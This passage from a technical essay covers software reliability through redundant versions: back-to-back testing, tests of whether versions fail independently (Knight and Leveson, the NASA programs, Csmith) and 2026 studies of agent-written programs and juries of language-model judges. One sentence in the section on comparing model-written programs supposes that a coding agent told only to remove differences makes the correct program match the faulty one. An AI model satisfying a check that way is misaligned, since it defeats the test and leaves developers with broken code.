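| One version, with every output checked correctly | 919 |
| Two versions that fail independently and never give the same wrong output | 460 |
| Two versions with one shared fault, same wrong output 90% of the time | about 9,200 |
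| The same, 99% of the time | about 92,000 |
| The same, every time | no number is enough |

Revealing a failure takes fewer inputs with two independent versions than with one, because either version may fail. Even 92,000 inputs may be practical when a computer checks the outputs, so a shared fault usually goes undetected only if it almost always produces the same wrong output in both versions. If the only output is a single yes or no, two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong answer.

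### What comparison found in NASA's 20 programs

Researchers also tested this method on the 20 avionics programs used to compare voting rules. They had a carefully tested reference program, so they could count the failures that comparison missed. In *Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability*, McAllister, Tai and Vouk (1987) ran groups of the programs on 200 random inputs at an early stage, when the programs still failed often.

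Back-to-back testing can miss a larger share of failures in a more reliable group of programs when their failures are strongly correlated. In a group of six programs with weakly correlated failures, the average program failed on 37.9% of inputs, and comparing pairs missed 22% of the inputs on which at least one program failed. In a group of four with strongly correlated failures, the average program failed on only 18.5% of inputs, but comparing pairs missed 55% of the inputs on which at least one failed.

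Much of the loss in the second group came from the tolerance used to compare numbers. The pairs agreed on 16.6% of all inputs even though at least one program had failed, but both programs were wrong on only 4.4%. On the other 12.2%, one program was close enough to the reference to count as right and the other was not, but their outputs were close enough to each other to match. Such an error is at most twice the tolerance of 0.0001, so most of the missed failures were probably harmless.

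Comparing more programs at once improved failure detection in both groups. Comparing all six programs in the first group missed no failures. Comparing all four in the second still missed 14% of the inputs on which at least one was wrong, though the four never all gave the same wrong output.

Vouk and McAllister's team later counted faults instead of failures. They tested all 20 programs on about 1,200 chosen and random inputs, corrected the faults, and then ran more than 900,000 further tests. They found about 80 faults. More than 65 of these did not consistently produce the same wrong output in two or more programs, so the team concluded that comparing two or three programs at a time could have detected them. This estimate was made after the faults were known, and it depends on the test inputs triggering each fault. At least 15 faults remained after the first 1,200 tests.

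Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Eleven programs failed to truncate a sensor reading to 12 bits correctly, although the specification explicitly required it. Seven programs crashed if every sensor had failed before they started, usually because they divided by zero. Different faults could also produce identical wrong outputs. Eight programs gave the same wrong value for a yes-or-no system status, although no single fault was common to all eight.

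During the tests, the researchers also found a fault in the reference program. A trusted reference is another version, so comparing a program with it will miss any mistake the two share.

### Random programs for C compilers

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run, suit back-to-back testing unusually well. Several independent C compilers already exist, so nobody has to write extra versions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, a tool they wrote, to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared a checksum of the variables' final values. With three or more compilers, a vote suggested which compiler was at fault. Comparing existing programs on random inputs in this way is called randomized differential testing.

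Most of the work went into making sure that a difference indicated a bug. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed integer overflow, after which a program has no fixed meaning. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. A random program containing any of these could give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore analyses each fragment as it generates it, discards any that might be unsafe and adds checks around risky arithmetic. The researchers also compared only compilers that used the same integer sizes.

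In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes them. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function, which then reported 1 as greater than 255.

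The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs. Adding random programs to the suites did not significantly increase the share of compiler code that the tests ran. The random programs were useful mainly because they combined ordinary language features in ways that the existing tests did not.

Csmith also found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after CompCert's developer had extended the proof, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the newest version in about six years of processor time.

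Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers, or even two unrelated ones, produce the same wrong result. They acknowledge that they would not have noticed an error that all the compilers shared. If such errors were common, though, one would also expect errors that only two or three compilers shared, which another compiler would have exposed.

They attribute this to most of the bugs being in the stages that optimise a program, where each compiler works on its own internal representation of the code. Two teams solving different internal problems have less opportunity to make the same mistake than two teams reading the same difficult sentence in a specification. But Csmith avoided the parts of C where a shared misreading is most likely. It generated no floating-point arithmetic, and its developers describe it as poor at finding departures from the standard. Compilers may therefore still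 share errors in those parts of the language.

### Checking a new version against the old one

Any change to a program produces a second version without separate development. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, a form of regression testing, to check that the change has not broken anything else. In two of the NASA programs, for example, an incomplete correction of the 12-bit fault introduced a more serious fault.

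Identical-and-wrong answers matter less here, since the purpose is to detect changes in behaviour and a mistake present in both versions is not new. Vouk and McAllister recommend listing in advance the inputs on which the outputs should differ. Unexpected differences then need investigation, as do unexpected agreements, which may mean that the intended change did not take effect.

Developers can make a large change in stages. To convert a program from Fortran to C, for example, they can translate a few routines, link them with the remaining Fortran and compare the mixed program with the original before translating more. Any difference then probably comes from the routines they just translated.

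Building the means to run and compare the versions also adds to the cost. Vouk and McAllister estimate that the method becomes cost-effective when developers can run somewhere between two and ten comparisons for the cost of one ordinary test. It is unlikely to be cost-effective if failures are obvious without it, as when a program crashes, or if developers already have a good acceptance test or a table of correct answers.

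Back-to-back testing seems well suited to large code translations by language models. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. He supervised up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude at a time. Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, was the main test of the new code. Separate instances of Claude also reviewed that code, in some stages comparing it with the old code. Sumner does not describe any systematic comparison of the two versions' outputs on generated inputs.

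The whole test suite passed before he merged the new code, but the translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. For certain text with an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last byte and the new one crashed. In another case, the new version printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Running both versions on many generated inputs might have caught these regressions earlier. The misprint would have been hard to find by looking only for crashes.

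Such a comparison would also have produced many differences that were not faults in the new version. One existing test required Bun to report an error when a configuration file was nested 25,000 levels deep. The new version used less memory to read the file and succeeded, so it failed the test. It also fixed 128 bugs in the old version, and each fix could show up as a difference.

The comparison can also miss mistakes that the new version copies from the old one. The translation copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code. The error was discovered because an unrelated mistake in the new version lowered a limit on stored filenames, so real projects began to reach the faulty line.

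### Comparing programs written by language models

Language models make it easy to produce extra versions, but also to accept a program too early. Ron and colleagues admitted a program to their experiment only if it passed 200 random tests, yet 21 of the 48 admitted programs later failed on at least one of a million inputs. A program with the average failure rate of those 48 has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests.

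Ron and colleagues compared every program with a reference they had written. Developers of new software usually have no reference, but comparing the generated programs with each other could have revealed much of the same information. About 81% of the 1,128 possible pairs among the 48 programs include at least one of the 27 that never failed. In those pairs, comparison would have exposed every failure of the other program.

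Pairs of faulty programs are less useful. The specification requires 15 yes-or-no conditions, which determine the rest of the output. If two programs get the same condition wrong on an input and make no other mistake, all 241 bits of their outputs match. Comparing more output values helps only if the mistake affects those values differently in the two programs.

A coding agent repairing a program can also start from an input on which the versions differ, but the difference alone doesn't identify which program to change. An agent told only to remove all differences could succeed by changing the correct program to match the faulty one. To avoid this, someone must first determine the correct output from the specification.

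### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Testers can also use the rate at which two versions disagree to find a lower limit on their average failure rate, even without knowing the right answers. If each input has only one right output, at least one version must be wrong whenever the two differ, so their average failure rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. In the first example, the versions disagree on 1.2% of inputs, so their average failure rate must be at least 0.6%. The true rate is 1%. The disagreement rate doesn't give an upper limit, because two versions that never disagree could both be wrong on every input.

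McAllister and colleagues tried a related estimate on nine of the NASA programs. They treated each program in turn as the reference, counted how often the others differed from it and averaged the results. They reported that this could give good estimates without a specially tested reference program. The method counts the reference's mistakes as errors in the other programs, which raises the estimate, but it misses errors when programs give the same wrong answer, which lowers it.

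With three versions, disagreement can even suggest which one is worst. If no two versions ever fail on the same input, the rate at which A and B disagree is the sum of their failure rates, and the same is true of the other pairs. Suppose A and B disagree on 1.5% of inputs, A and C on 1.2%, and B and C on 0.7%. A's failure rate is then

(1.5 + 1.2 − 0.7)/2 = 1.0%,

and the same calculation gives 0.5% for B and 0.2% for C.

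Now suppose that B and C also share a fault that makes them give the same wrong output on another 1% of inputs, where A is right. B and C still disagree on 0.7% of inputs, but A now disagrees with B on 2.5% and with C on 2.2%. The calculation doubles A's estimated failure rate to 2.0% and leaves the other two unchanged, although A fails no more often than before. The true rates are 1.0% for A, 1.5% for B and 1.2% for C, so A is the most reliable version even though its estimated failure rate is by far the highest.

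## Testing whether versions fail on the same inputs

The calculation that made A look like the worst of three versions assumed that no two versions ever fail on the same input. The calculation for independent voting makes a milder assumption, that versions fail together only as often as they would by chance. Anyone with several versions and a trusted source of correct answers can test this second assumption.

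### Comparing coincident failures with chance

The test has four steps:

1. Run every version on the same n inputs and record whether each output is correct.
2. Divide each version's number of failures by n to get its failure rate.
3. From these rates, calculate the probability P that two or more versions would fail on an input if their failures were independent.
4. Compare nP, the number of coincident failures that chance predicts, with K, the number that occurred.

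For step 3, let P₀ be the probability that no version fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. If three versions each fail on 1% of 10,000 inputs, P₀ is 0.99³ = 0.970299 and P₁ is 3 × 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.029403. P is therefore 0.000298, so we would expect about three coincident failures by chance.

The count will vary from one set of inputs to another, so the last step expresses the excess in standard deviations:

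z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If the three versions fail together on 20 inputs, z is about 9.9. If the versions failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 in only about one experiment in a hundred.

Like phi, the test ignores what the wrong outputs were.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Earlier experiments had found faults that several versions shared, but their designs did not allow a test of whether versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described an experiment designed to test this.

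Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives radar echoes as points in a plane and evaluates 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then determines whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the problem's specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

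Knight and Leveson took several precautions against misleading results. The students could not discuss the work with each other and had to send questions by email. They all used the same function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests differed for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program, which had already run on several million test cases.

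The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 that the published z of 100.51 implies for independent failures. The excess was far larger for groups of three or more. With independent failures at the individual rates, three or more programs would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. They did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

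Programs from opposite sides of the country failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. They describe two of the shared mistakes in detail:

- Four students compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic, either comparison would do. But cosines change very slowly near 0° and 180°. The cosines of 1° and 1.1° differ by only about 0.003%, so a comparison that ignores small differences may treat the angles as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.
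- To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was 0° but forgot that it could also be 180°. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times. Whenever the second failed, so did the first.

Knight and Leveson suggest that the programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistake. They did not blame the specification. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that compilers and ordinary tests catch most of the faults peculiar to one program, which leaves a disproportionate number of shared faults after testing.

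### The dispute over the experiment

The criticism came mainly from Avizienis, who had helped found N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and that using his method rigorously would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were used only to decide which programs could enter the experiment. They also pointed out that the programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was far lower than the 0.27 in Kelly's experiment at UCLA, though they acknowledged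 that Kelly's inputs may have been unusually difficult.

The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. In their own experiment, different faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused failures on the same input. The UCLA researchers had published no failure rates, so no one could apply the independence test to their programs. A group led by David Eckhardt, which included Kelly, applied it to the 20 NASA programs and also rejected independence.

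The critics also argued that a larger task gives programmers more room to differ. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six for the anti-missile program, though both programs were small by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson replied that much of the extra length prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever at least two versions failed, even though a voter can detect the problem if the wrong outputs differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that delivers no result has failed too, since otherwise any program could be perfectly reliable by always aborting. This disagreement is about how dangerous a failed vote is, not whether the versions fail independently.

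All the experiments in the dispute used student programmers, so none could show how professionals would do. One Irvine participant, however, had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program had failures that were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

The critics were partly right about the development process. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with Rockwell that used Avizienis's stricter rules and much more acceptance testing. After the second round of tests, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. No shared fault affected more than two versions, whereas one of Knight and Leveson's had affected four. Even the versions that had passed only the first round failed about 13 times less often in groups of three than alone. For the NASA programs, the improvement was about four times. Bishop attributes most of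 the improvement in the Rockwell experiment to better programs with fewer shared faults. These results did not show that the remaining failures were independent.

Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used its data to calculate that three-version votes failed 19 times less often than single versions. Judging by the published failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 30.

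### Why separate teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never influence each other. They considered the population of programs that programmers might write for a specification, and defined the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share of those programs that fail on it.

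If someone picks two programs at random, the probability that both fail on a given input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value expected if failures are independent. The second is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, randomly chosen programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

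Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins in one of two conditions, chosen at random. In one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in the other 60%. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, not 25%, because they are always tossed in the same condition.

With software, the difference can be much greater. Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 10% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A single program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. On a hard input, each version in a three-version vote has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the vote also fails half the time. Its failure rate is therefore 5%, the same as a single program's. If the versions failed independently, the rate would be 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³, or about 0.7%.

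The result depends on how many programs each hard input defeats:

| Share of programs that a hard input defeats | One version fails | Three-version vote fails | Three-version vote, if failures were independent | Vote with a very large number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 60% | 6% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 10% |

In all three rows, a single version is right at least 94% of the time. Under the independence model, that would be more than enough for voting to help, but voting doesn't help in the second row and makes results worse in the third. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot increase the average failure rate if no input causes more than half of the programs to fail. When some inputs do, adding versions may lower the failure rate at first and then raise it. In one of their examples, seven versions worked best.

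Under their model, a very reliable system can also need more versions than independence implies. They considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it would take 17. They chose this distribution of difficulty across inputs for illustration, because almost no one had measured it in real programs.

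The formula describes an average over programs that people might have written. A particular pair can do better than this average, and two programs with different faults may never fail on the same input. But a developer who has only a specification and a plan to hire separate teams cannot count on getting such a pair.

### What makes an input difficult

An input can be difficult because it exposes errors that other inputs hide, even if programmers find nothing in it hard to understand. Bishop calls this effect error masking, and he and a colleague discovered it in programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions is true. If it evaluates one condition wrongly, the error changes the answer only when all the others are false. On most inputs, another condition is true and hides the error.

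Suppose that two programs make independent internal errors, each with probability e, and that the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs. Each program fails with probability 0.1e, and both fail with probability 0.1e². If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability only 0.01e². Coincident failures are therefore ten times as common as they would be if failures were independent, even though the internal errors are independent.

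Many of the conditions in Knight and Leveson's problem have this form, because they are true if any suitable set of radar points meets a requirement. Bishop cites an analysis in which masking could raise the rate of coincident failure by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. If so, Knight and Leveson's tenfold excess would be a poor guide to other programs. But the NASA programs still failed together even though they had few opportunities for masking.

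One reason was that different faults took effect at the same moments. The NASA programs had to detect broken sensors and ignore them. A program that ignored too many sensors and one that ignored too few were both likely to go wrong just after a sensor failed, even though their faults were otherwise unrelated.

### Changing the method to change the difficulty

If difficulty depends on how people write a program, different methods may make different inputs difficult. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Let θ₁ be the difficulty of an input for programs written by one method and θ₂ its difficulty for programs written by another. Then

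P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose the first method produces programs that fail half the time on one tenth of the inputs, and the second does the same on a different tenth. Each program fails on 5% of inputs. Two programs written by the same method would fail together on 2.5% of inputs, but two written by different methods would never fail together.

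Bishop found real faults that behaved this way in the reactor protection programs. One program always returned 1 for a certain yes-or-no value when it failed, and another always returned 0. Since the first could fail only when the correct value was 0 and the second only when it was 1, they never failed on the same input.

Such a result requires methods that change which inputs are hard. Using different programming languages may not do that if the difficulty comes from the geometry or from an ambiguous sentence. Bishop reports that in the early experiments the choice of language seemed to have little effect on the number of shared faults.

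Testing can also change the pattern of difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, by Peter Popov and Littlewood, examines whether debugging might make each version more reliable but leave the versions less diverse. The data on real programs are mixed. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the four worst programs from Knight and Leveson's 27, the advantage of a three-version vote fell from a factor of 19 to a factor of 7, then rose unevenly as they removed more. In the NASA data, the advantage ranged from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 64 depending on which sensors had failed, and it tended to be smaller where the single versions were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that diversity might not always be cheaper than making one good version.

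### When no coincident failures appear

A large z is good evidence against independence, but if failures are rare, a small z is only weak evidence for it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing (8,760 hours) would probably reveal no coincident failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate that the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. The true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

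The software in a critical aircraft system may need to fail less than once in a billion hours, so testing is not a practical way to measure how often its versions fail together. In any experiment short enough to run, researchers can observe coincident failures only in much less reliable systems. Applying the results to flight software means assuming that the same pattern continues at failure rates no one has observed.

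Experience in service does not settle the question either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of a catastrophic software design failure in the aircraft and railway systems that used diverse programs. But the manufacturers had published little data, and a single, carefully developed program might have done as well. Diverse versions had sometimes disagreed in service, but a passing hardware fault could also cause a disagreement. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

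### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment, using coding agents to write the programs. Of the 69 combinations of agent system, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others delivered no usable program, five crashed immediately and four returned a wrong output.

On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115 (z = 29.2). The excess was larger within each language. For instance, the 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

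Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent them from failing on the same inputs. Phi could be computed for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of these pairs had a phi of exactly 1, meaning both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A phi of 1 was also common between programs from different agent systems.

Three-version votes nevertheless cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the published totals make it possible to infer how. The totals fit a population in which 18 programs all fail on one set of 419 inputs. A trio then fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of them along with one of the other 30 programs, and 816 ways to choose three:

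153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 trios, out of 17,296.

These trios alone would give an average of 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 131 failures. Ron and colleagues do not give this breakdown. It is inferred, but other totals support it. They report 5,452 trios with at least one failure, 46 more than the 5,406 above. Two further programs that fail together on ten other inputs would account for the difference, since they form a trio with each of the remaining 46 programs. The 419 inputs and these ten also add up to the 429 coincident failures.

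On this reading, 157 of an average program's 387 failures were on the shared inputs and 230 were on other inputs. Voting removed nearly all of the 230, most of which came from the one very bad program, but it reduced the 157 only to 131. On each shared input, 18 of the 48 programs failed, or 37.5%, not far below the 50% at which voting stops helping. Five-version votes would have lowered the average only to about 111.

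The circle mistake, which Ron and colleagues found in the code for two of the 15 conditions, probably accounts for all 419 inputs. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. A program with this mistake may therefore report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

Some of the less common faults resemble those of 1986. Programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle in the opposite direction from the reference program, so they compared it with a threshold slightly above 180° instead of slightly below. As with the cosines, the two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the comparison treats nearly equal values as equal. Ron and colleagues attribute this fault to an ambiguity in the specification.

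### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification cannot show how often such a widespread mistake occurs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, since these would reveal little about how failures overlap. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

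They measured overlap separately for each pair of programs. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. The overlap score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual number exceeds the expected number. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected number is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, their score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.

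The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures overlap more under difficult conditions. But the correlation probably increased less than the scores did. The score equals phi multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it rises with T even if phi stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, and that difference alone would raise a score of 2.04 to about 3.0.

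Voting improved average reliability only slightly, from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. Five-version votes achieved 44% of the gain that Nogueira and colleagues calculated for independent failures, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to about 0.95.

The choice of model mattered most:

| What the three versions had in common | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share when it varied |
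|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Results also varied widely between pairs of models. Programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, with an average overlap score of 0.80, and five-version votes among these programs achieved 69% of the possible gain. Five-version votes that combined programs from two of the weaker models were less reliable than the individual programs that voted.

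The researchers then read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, most of 34 faulty programs had made the same mistake, although they failed in 16 different patterns and so looked diverse. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. In another problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them.

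### Two verdicts on similar evidence

Both 2026 studies reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but their practical conclusions differ. Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy. Nogueira and colleagues consider the gains modest and advise developers to measure the best single model first. In their data, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

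The studies disagree largely because they compare the vote with different baselines. Ron and colleagues compare it with an average program, and one program accounted for more than half of all the failures in their experiment. If the population is as inferred above, leaving that program out gives an average of 173 failures for single programs and 123 for trios. Voting then removes only 29% of failures, whereas it would have removed nearly all of them if the programs had failed independently. This fits Nogueira and colleagues' conclusion better than the fall from 387 to 131 does.

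Voting reduced failures much more for the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students. Excluding the worst of those programs, Littlewood and colleagues' figures give about 354 failures per million inputs for a single version and 32 for a three-version vote, an 11-fold improvement compared with 1.4-fold for the agents. On this specification, the programs written by people had more varied failures. The comparison depends heavily on the circle mistake, though, because without it voting would have removed almost all of the agents' failures.

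Nogueira and colleagues' average over 224 problems is therefore a better guide to what voting would add on a new task. It is still limited, because contest problems are short and self-contained and the study did not include the largest models available. The comparison with the best model also assumes that a developer knows which model is best, which Nogueira and colleagues determined using reliable tests for every problem. A developer without such tests might have picked a weaker model, and voting offers some protection against that.

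The same is true of Ron and colleagues' programs. A developer who chose one of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex, none of which ever failed, would have gained nothing from a vote. Voting protected other developers from choosing the worst program, but did much less to protect them from the circle mistake. Back-to-back testing would have worked better against that mistake, because about 18 programs disagreed with the other 30 on each of the 419 inputs.

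## Assembling a jury of models and reading its verdict

Developers can run a program and compare its output with a reference, but they can't run a summary, a chat reply or a piece of legal advice. They often ask language models to judge such work, and they use a jury of several models because any single judge has its quirks. A jury works as follows:

1. Give every judge the same item and the same instructions. The item may be one response to grade, a response with a reference answer to check it against, or two responses to compare.
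2. Collect the verdicts separately, so that no judge sees another's.
3. Combine them, usually by a majority vote for labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", or by an average for scores.

One faulty judge can shift an average score. If two judges give a reply 2 out of 5 and the third gives everything 5, the average is 3, but the median is still 2. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that, in its model of a jury, one corrupted judge can bias the usual pooled score without limit, and it proposes a more robust way to combine scores. A five-point scale limits the bias, but one judge in three can still shift the average by up to 1.33 points.

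Letting the judges confer doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had three small models criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. No debate was as accurate as its strongest member working alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can spread.

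Juries became a common proposal after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested three fairly small models from different companies as a replacement for GPT-4, then the usual judge. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The table gives their agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

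| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at about a seventh of the cost. But GPT-4 was not on the jury, so this comparison doesn't measure what voting added. Later studies usually compare a jury with its own best member. This jury's kappa was 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's on the first two datasets and 0.006 lower on the third. GPT-4 was also sensitive to its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

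### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the label shows whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it shows which of two explanations is more plausible. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

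On MNLI, the failure correlation, phi, averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. The effective number of votes turns this into a count. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and suppose that every judge's score has variance σ² and every pair has the same phi. The average score of k judges then has variance

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1) × phi].

For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

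n = k / [1 + (k − 1) × phi] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviews with similar people than from the same number of unrelated interviews. Five of these judges amount to 1.96 independent votes on average. As k grows, n approaches 1/phi, so even an unlimited number of them would amount to only about 2.6.

Kohli also ran the jury on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The last column is an estimate of how accurate the vote would have been if the judges had erred independently.

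| Dataset | Mean phi | Effective votes | Jury | Best judge | Jury, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury's only win, on MNLI, was by two items in 1,000.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and their unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about once in 5,000 rather than once in 11. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Agreement was still informative, since the jury was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

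Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Phi averaged 0.389 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

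### Cleverer weighting

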